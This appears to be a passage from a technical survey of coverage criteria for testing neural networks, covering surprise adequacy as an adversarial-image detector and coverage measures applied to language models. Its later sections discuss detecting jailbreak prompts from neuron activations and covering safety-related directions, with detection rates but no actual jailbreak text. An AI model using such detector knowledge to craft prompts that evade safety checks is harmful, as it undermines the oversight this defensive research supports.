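In their 2026 critique of NLC, Kim and colleagues reject the premise that perturbed images make a weak test set if the network's label for them doesn't change. The perturbation still moves these images towards the boundary between two classes. Retraining can shift that boundary slightly, and images just on the correct side of it may be the first that the network misclassifies, so testers have good reason to keep them.

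They backed this up with mutation testing. They used DeepCrime, a tool that imitates mistakes developers make when training networks, to produce 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of them, and a perturbed version in which every image kept its original label exposed 46.

A difference of two faults out of 101 is too small to show that the perturbed images are better, but it does show that they aren't much worse, which contradicts the assumption that they are a weak test set. However, Kim and colleagues describe perturbing the original test set, while Yuan and colleagues perturbed a sample of 1,000. A sample a tenth of the size might well have found fewer faults than the full test set, so the order Yuan and colleagues expected could still be right for the sets they used.

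Much of this dispute comes from using one experiment to answer two questions. A criterion that measures how thorough a test set is may reasonably rise when somebody adds correctly classified images from near a decision boundary, but the same rise is a false alarm if the criterion is meant to warn of wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues' control helps check the warnings, while Kim and colleagues' objection is about thoroughness.

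Kim and colleagues also criticise the field's reliance on adversarial images. A set of only adversarial images can reveal many errors and still have low coverage because it leaves ordinary cases untested, just as a single test that crashes a program may run only a few of its lines. They point out that developers also count mistakes in the training code and badly chosen settings as faults. Ordinary images that the network gets wrong matter more than adversarial ones when nobody is attacking the system, but Kim and colleagues note that they have received little attention.

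### Classifying one image at a time

In their 2018 study, Kim and colleagues used surprise adequacy to classify individual images as clean or adversarial. They used each of five attacks to make adversarial versions of all 10,000 test images in MNIST and all 10,000 in CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained a classifier on 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, then tested it on the other 9,000 of each.

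The classifier is a logistic regression that converts a single input, the surprise score, into a probability that the image is adversarial. As long as a higher score gives a higher probability, the ranking of the images stays the same, so the ROC-AUC is the same as that of the surprise score alone.

The MNIST network was 99.31% accurate. The distance version of surprise, computed from all 320 neurons, had a ROC-AUC between 97.0% and 99.4% for every attack. When computed from a single layer other than the last hidden one, both versions had a ROC-AUC of at least 94.4%, and they reached 100% on FGSM.

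The last hidden layer was an exception only for the likelihood version, whose ROC-AUC there was 93.3% on FGSM, 81.7% on BIM-A and 38.0% on CW. The CW images were on average less surprising than the clean ones, so the score ranked them the wrong way round. Reversing the score would give 62%, but an operator would first have to know that the attack was CW. In the same layer, the distance version scored above 97% on all five attacks. The likelihood version's sensitivity to the choice of neurons may explain part of this difference.

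CIFAR-10 was much harder. The table shows the ROC-AUC for the worst and best of the 11 layers tested:

| Attack | Likelihood, single layer | Distance, single layer | Distance, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 59.3% to 93.3% | 65.0% to 83.3% | 76.8% |
| BIM-A | 51.9% to 62.7% | 62.3% to 71.4% | 72.9% |
| BIM-B | 63.3% to 99.8% | 61.6% to 90.5% | 71.7% |
| JSMA | 67.0% to 83.0% | 73.9% to 90.5% | 89.0% |
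| CW | 56.2% to 80.4% | 79.1% to 94.5% | 92.8% |

The paper's introduction reports a ROC-AUC of up to 94.53% on CIFAR-10. That figure comes from the distance version's best layer, on the attack it detects best. The same layer scored 70.4% on FGSM and 70.7% on BIM-A. Kim and colleagues found the best layer by comparing results on the test images, so the 94.53% would probably be somewhat lower on new images.

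Someone running a detector has to choose a layer without knowing which attack to expect. No single layer, with either version of surprise, kept the ROC-AUC above 71.1% for all five attacks. Using all the neurons with the distance version gave a minimum of 71.7%, which is better than guessing but far below 94.53%.

The best layer also differs between attacks and between versions. Against FGSM, the likelihood version scored highest in an early layer (93.3%) and lowest in the deepest (59.3%). The distance version did best in the deepest layer against BIM-B, JSMA and CW. Kim and colleagues conclude that the distance version benefits from deeper layers and that no such rule holds for the likelihood version. Against FGSM, however, the distance version scored 13 points lower in the deepest layer than in its best one.

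Detection differed most between the two versions of BIM. In one deep layer, the likelihood version of the score detected BIM-B almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 99.8%, but did hardly better than guessing on BIM-A, with 51.9%. In this layer, the score seems to measure how far an image has moved from the training data. It clearly isn't detecting wrong answers, because both attacks change the label. This fits the coverage results on the same network, where BIM-B contributed most to the rise.

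Part of the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 may come from the clean images. The CIFAR-10 network was only 82.27% accurate, so it misclassified nearly a fifth of them. Surprise tends to be higher for misclassified images. A high score for a misclassified clean image counts against the detector, even though a warning would have been justified. Comparing attacks with only the correctly classified clean images would show how well the score detects attacks, and a separate comparison could show how well it detects errors of any kind.

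This experiment has no noise control either. All the clean images were unaltered, so a detector could do well just by recognising that pixels had been changed. The bucket counts in Yuan and colleagues' control suggest that this is a concern for the distance version with PGD, which is closely related to BIM. It seems less serious with CW, because the harmless CW images filled few or no new buckets. The distance version's high scores on CW are therefore more convincing than its scores on BIM-B.

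All of these detection results come from small networks trained in 2018, and they don't show how well the score would work on current vision models. The activation-based detectors from 2025 and 2026 described earlier, such as Guglielmo and Masana's ranking method, were tested on images from other sources, so their ROC-AUCs aren't comparable with these. Detection rates measured on a fixed set of attacks may also not hold against attackers who know which detector is in use.

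## Coverage criteria on language models

Researchers designed most coverage criteria for networks in which each neuron has one activation per input. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each neuron produces a separate activation for every token. Most language models are transformers, built from blocks with two kinds of layer. An attention layer can pass information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately.

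### Reducing a text to one number per neuron

Suppose a neuron's activations for a five-token text are 0, 0, 4, 0 and 1. The average is 1, the maximum is 4, and the last value is 1. With a threshold of 2, the neuron counts as active only if the tester uses the maximum.

Ren and colleagues average over all the tokens. This takes little computation, but it can hide a strong response to one word in a long text. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, use only the last token of the prompt. In the models they tested, a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token can reflect the whole prompt. They also measured the first ten tokens of the model's answer. In the three larger of their four models, the differences between kinds of prompt shrank as the answer went on.

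*LeCov* (2024) proposes criteria for attention layers. It reports that an attention output in LLaMA-7B contains 4,096 numbers, and reduces them to statistics such as their mean and variance before dividing the range of values into sections.

Free text also makes errors harder to define, since a question can have many good answers and a sentence can have many good translations. Ren and colleagues score translations and summaries with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text. Safety studies count harmful answers instead.

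### Which criteria become too expensive

LeNet-5 has 268 neurons, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has roughly 750,000 under Ren and colleagues' definition, which counts the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers and some intermediate values. This increase most affects criteria that count combinations of neurons. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 11 billion groups of three, and DeepCT would need to cover eight on/off combinations for each group.

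Ren and colleagues exclude DeepCT and DeepPath for this reason, and top-k coverage because it also requires a lot of computation. They exclude importance-driven coverage and neuron path coverage because both need layer-wise relevance propagation, which they consider impractical for testing and unsuitable for models that generate text. They do not test transfer-knowledge coverage.

Criteria that compare tests with the training data are also hard to apply to language models. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the activations for 8,000 prompts, which they put at 0.0002% of the training data. They therefore excluded surprise adequacy, k-multisection coverage and boundary coverage. The last two need little storage, because they use only each neuron's minimum and maximum activation, but finding those values means running the model on all its training data again.

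Ren and colleagues could include k-multisection and boundary coverage because they fine-tuned each model for a specific task on a much smaller training set. An activation outside the range seen in fine-tuning is unusual for the task, but the model may have produced it many times during its original training.

### Typos that change the answer and typos that don't

Ren and colleagues studied six models and six tasks. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT are encoder-only models, which turn a text into an internal representation. GPT-2 and Llama-2 are decoder-only models, which write text one token at a time, and T5 combines an encoder with a decoder. The four classification tasks were identifying the topic of a news story, judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and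 summarisation.

For classification, they compared three sets of 5,000 texts:

- **Original texts** come from the test set, with equal numbers from each class. The model classifies all of them correctly.
- **Noisy texts** are copies with altered characters or words that leave the model's answer unchanged.
- **Adversarial texts** are copies that three standard attacks have altered until the answer changes.

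In one example, the model correctly judges that two questions differ in meaning. Changing "How" to "Htow" has no effect, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" makes the model treat the questions as equivalent.

Adding adversarial texts to the originals raised Llama-2's boundary coverage from 45.0% to as much as 67.5%. Taken alone, this looks like strong evidence that the criterion responds to errors. But noisy texts had nearly the same effect, as the increases in percentage points show:

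| Criterion | Decoder-only: noisy / adversarial | Encoder-only: noisy / adversarial | Encoder-decoder: noisy / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection, *k* = 100 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Neuron boundary | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong neuron activation | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
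| Causality-aware | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Causality-aware coverage estimates the share of connections between neurons for which the tests reveal a causal effect. At a threshold of 0.25, the original texts already covered 100% of BERT's neurons, so neuron coverage could not increase.

Adversarial texts raised the scores only slightly more than noisy texts, which raised them by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The abstract gives the average difference as 0.32 points, while one passage in the results gives 0.28. Averaging the published differences over all 33 configurations (eleven criteria and settings on three types of model) gives 0.23. The clearest exception is neuron coverage at the highest threshold on decoder-only models, where adversarial texts had about twice the effect of noisy ones.

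Ren and colleagues repeated each comparison on five subsamples and ran paired t-tests. The advantage was significant (p < 0.05) in 16 configurations and not significant in 10. In the other seven, they report no change to test. The small advantage is therefore often repeatable, but the p-values may be too low because subsamples of the same texts are not independent. For boundary coverage on encoder-decoder models, the test of whether adversarial texts had the larger effect gave p = 0.064, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where noisy texts had the larger average effect.

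The noise control may also be imperfect. Noise and attacks alter the text in similar ways, but an attack continues until the answer changes, so it may alter more of the text. This difference would tend to exaggerate the effect of errors, which strengthens the case that these criteria mostly respond to altered text.

### Why neural coverage fell

Ren and colleagues tested two versions of neural coverage (NLC). The plain version uses every text, while the other ignores texts that would lower the score, so its result depends on the order of the texts. Adding adversarial texts lowered the plain score in every case, for example from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177 on Llama-2.

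The score is built from variances and covariances, and a new activation lowers a neuron's variance if it is close enough to the mean. With *n* earlier activations, mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the variance falls when:

|*x* − *μ*| < *σ* · √((*n* + 1) / *n*)

For thousands of texts, the limit is almost exactly one standard deviation. Duplicating every original text would leave the score unchanged, so the drop means that the altered texts produced activations closer to the average or weakened the relationships between neurons. Neither effect would show that the larger test set is worse.

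### Diversity and balance

The criteria did better at recognising varied test sets. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two sets of slightly altered copies of a small subset, one as large as the original set and one larger. They expected the originals to score highest, then the larger set of copies, then the smaller. This order held in 26 of 33 classification configurations. With translation and summarisation included, their tables show that it held in 44 of 55, though the text gives the total as 56.

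Boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage and causality-aware coverage always gave the expected order, while the two versions of neural coverage (NLC) did so in only 4 of 10 cases. Yuan and colleagues found the reverse on images, where only NLC passed the same kind of test. But the plain version of NLC always gave the original texts a score at least 45% higher than either set of copies. Its failures came from ranking the smaller set of copies above the larger one, which is at most a minor fault if the extra copies add almost nothing new.

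The class-balance experiment used three sets of texts: 2,500 from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. The scores rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. On Llama-2, boundary coverage was 31.3%, 32.7% and 45.0%. Adding 2,500 texts from the same class raised coverage by 1.4 points, while adding 2,500 from a second class raised it by 13.7. This is good evidence that the score depends on the variety of the texts as well as their number, although a tester with labelled texts could count the classes instead.

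### Using coverage to generate texts

Ren and colleagues also generated 10,000 new texts from 1,000 originals by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Random changes produced 1,589 adversarial texts. In the guided versions, the program kept texts that raised coverage and altered them again:

| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
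| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the success rate by 4.56 percentage points according to the abstract, or 3.35 according to the introduction. This produced 29% more adversarial texts and took less than five minutes of extra computation. On translation and summarisation, the altered texts lowered BLEU by 10.65% with all three criteria and by 7.11% without guidance, but the guidance took over two hours.

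Coverage may not explain all of the guided program's advantage, because that program could alter a text repeatedly and move further from the original, whereas the unguided one altered only the original texts. A fairer baseline would also keep altered texts for further changes, but choose them at random.

### Telling harmful prompts from ordinary ones

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model give an answer it would normally refuse. Zhou and colleagues started with 1,500 ordinary instructions, then either added 500 other prompts or replaced 500 of the instructions with them. The table shows the average relative change in neuron coverage of the attention layers for four models:

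| 500 prompts | Added | Replacing ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of ordinary instructions | +3.2% | −4.0% |
| Plain harmful questions | +6.2% | −0.1% |
| Jailbreaks | +15.2% | +10.7% |

The replacement test is fairer because it keeps the number of prompts the same. Plain harmful questions added no more coverage than ordinary instructions, but jailbreaks added much more. This suggests that coverage depends more on the unusual form of jailbreaks, such as long role-play templates, than on harmful content. The effect was also largest on Pythia-12B, which has no safety training for a jailbreak to bypass. Zhou and colleagues accept that unusual templates may explain part of the difference in such models. Replacing instructions with jailbreaks hardly changed neuron coverage in the feed-forward layers.

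They also built a detector for individual prompts, a small network that classifies a prompt as ordinary or a jailbreak from the number of active attention neurons in each block. Its average accuracy was 93.6% over three models and six sets of prompts. On Llama-2, it wrongly flagged 4.4% of ordinary instructions similar to its training examples and 8.6% of questions from another dataset. On Pythia-12B, it wrongly flagged 17.9% of the questions from that other dataset. Harmless requests written in jailbreak-style templates would be a useful noise control, since a detector that relies on a prompt's form would flag them too.

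Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested rephotographed images, ran nearly the opposite experiment in *RACC*. They added either harmless instructions or successful jailbreaks to harmful prompts. The harmless instructions raised the average of five neuron-based criteria by 21.6% on one benchmark and 43.3% on another, while the jailbreaks raised it by only 9.6% and 12.9%. Together, the two studies suggest that neuron-based criteria respond to whatever differs from the prompts already in the test set, so a rise is a warning of an attack only if everything else stays the same.

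### Covering safety directions

Wei and colleagues propose measuring coverage along directions related to safety instead of neuron by neuron. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model and use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which the activations vary most. A new prompt's score on direction *j* is:

*f<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) = *v<sub>j</sub>* · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*)

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for prompt *x*, *μ* is the average over the 100 prompts, and *v<sub>j</sub>* is direction *j*. Six criteria use the resulting scores. For example, one counts the directions on which at least one prompt scores above a threshold, and another counts the pairs of directions where a single prompt scores highly on both. Counting pairs limits the number of targets to 2,016.

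Jailbreaks raised the average of these six scores by 7.7% and 17.9% on the two benchmarks, while harmless instructions raised it by only 0.8% and 2.7%. Randomly chosen harmful prompts, the fairest comparison, raised it by 5.8% and 11.0%. Successful jailbreaks therefore raised the scores modestly more on average, but they had no advantage for Vicuna-7B on the first benchmark.

The low response to harmless instructions is partly due to the design, which takes its directions only from harmful prompts. This design suits a tester looking for gaps in a set of attacks, but it would not help someone check whether a model refuses too many harmless requests.

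### Covering learned features

The features of a sparse autoencoder are another alternative to neurons. The autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can use a language model to label each feature in words.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer et al., 2025) measured which features ten common benchmarks activate in Llama-3.1-8B. Together, the benchmarks missed 314 features, about 1%, but individually all but one missed at least 30%. One of the 314 was labelled "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". A tester can write a prompt from that label, which is a clear advantage over a list of inactive neurons.

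An arithmetic benchmark need not activate features about football, so a low coverage score is not necessarily a defect. When Bohacek and colleagues used a language model to judge relevance, it classified between 5% and 35% of Llama's features as relevant to each benchmark. They also point out that the method can't reveal concepts missing from the autoencoder, and that an active feature doesn't show that the model is competent.

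Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, link feature coverage to performance, but for training data rather than tests. They take each feature's highest activation over a text's tokens and count the task-relevant features that a dataset activates. This score had a correlation of 0.95 with the performance of models trained on the data. By writing examples for missing features, they matched the instruction-following results of a 300,000-example dataset with 2,000 examples. This supports the idea that missing features matter, although good training examples do not necessarily expose errors well.

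### Distance from the frontier

All these models are far from the current frontier. The largest is Gemma-2-27B, which Zhou and colleagues tested in 2024, and most of the others have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The criteria require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't apply them to leading models whose developers keep the weights private.

Ren and colleagues report similar results for models ranging from BERT (110 million parameters) to Llama-2 (7 billion), and conclude that size does not affect how well the criteria work within this range. But the models also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. For much larger models, they expect that averaging all the activations will take too much computation, and they suggest finding a representative subset to measure instead.
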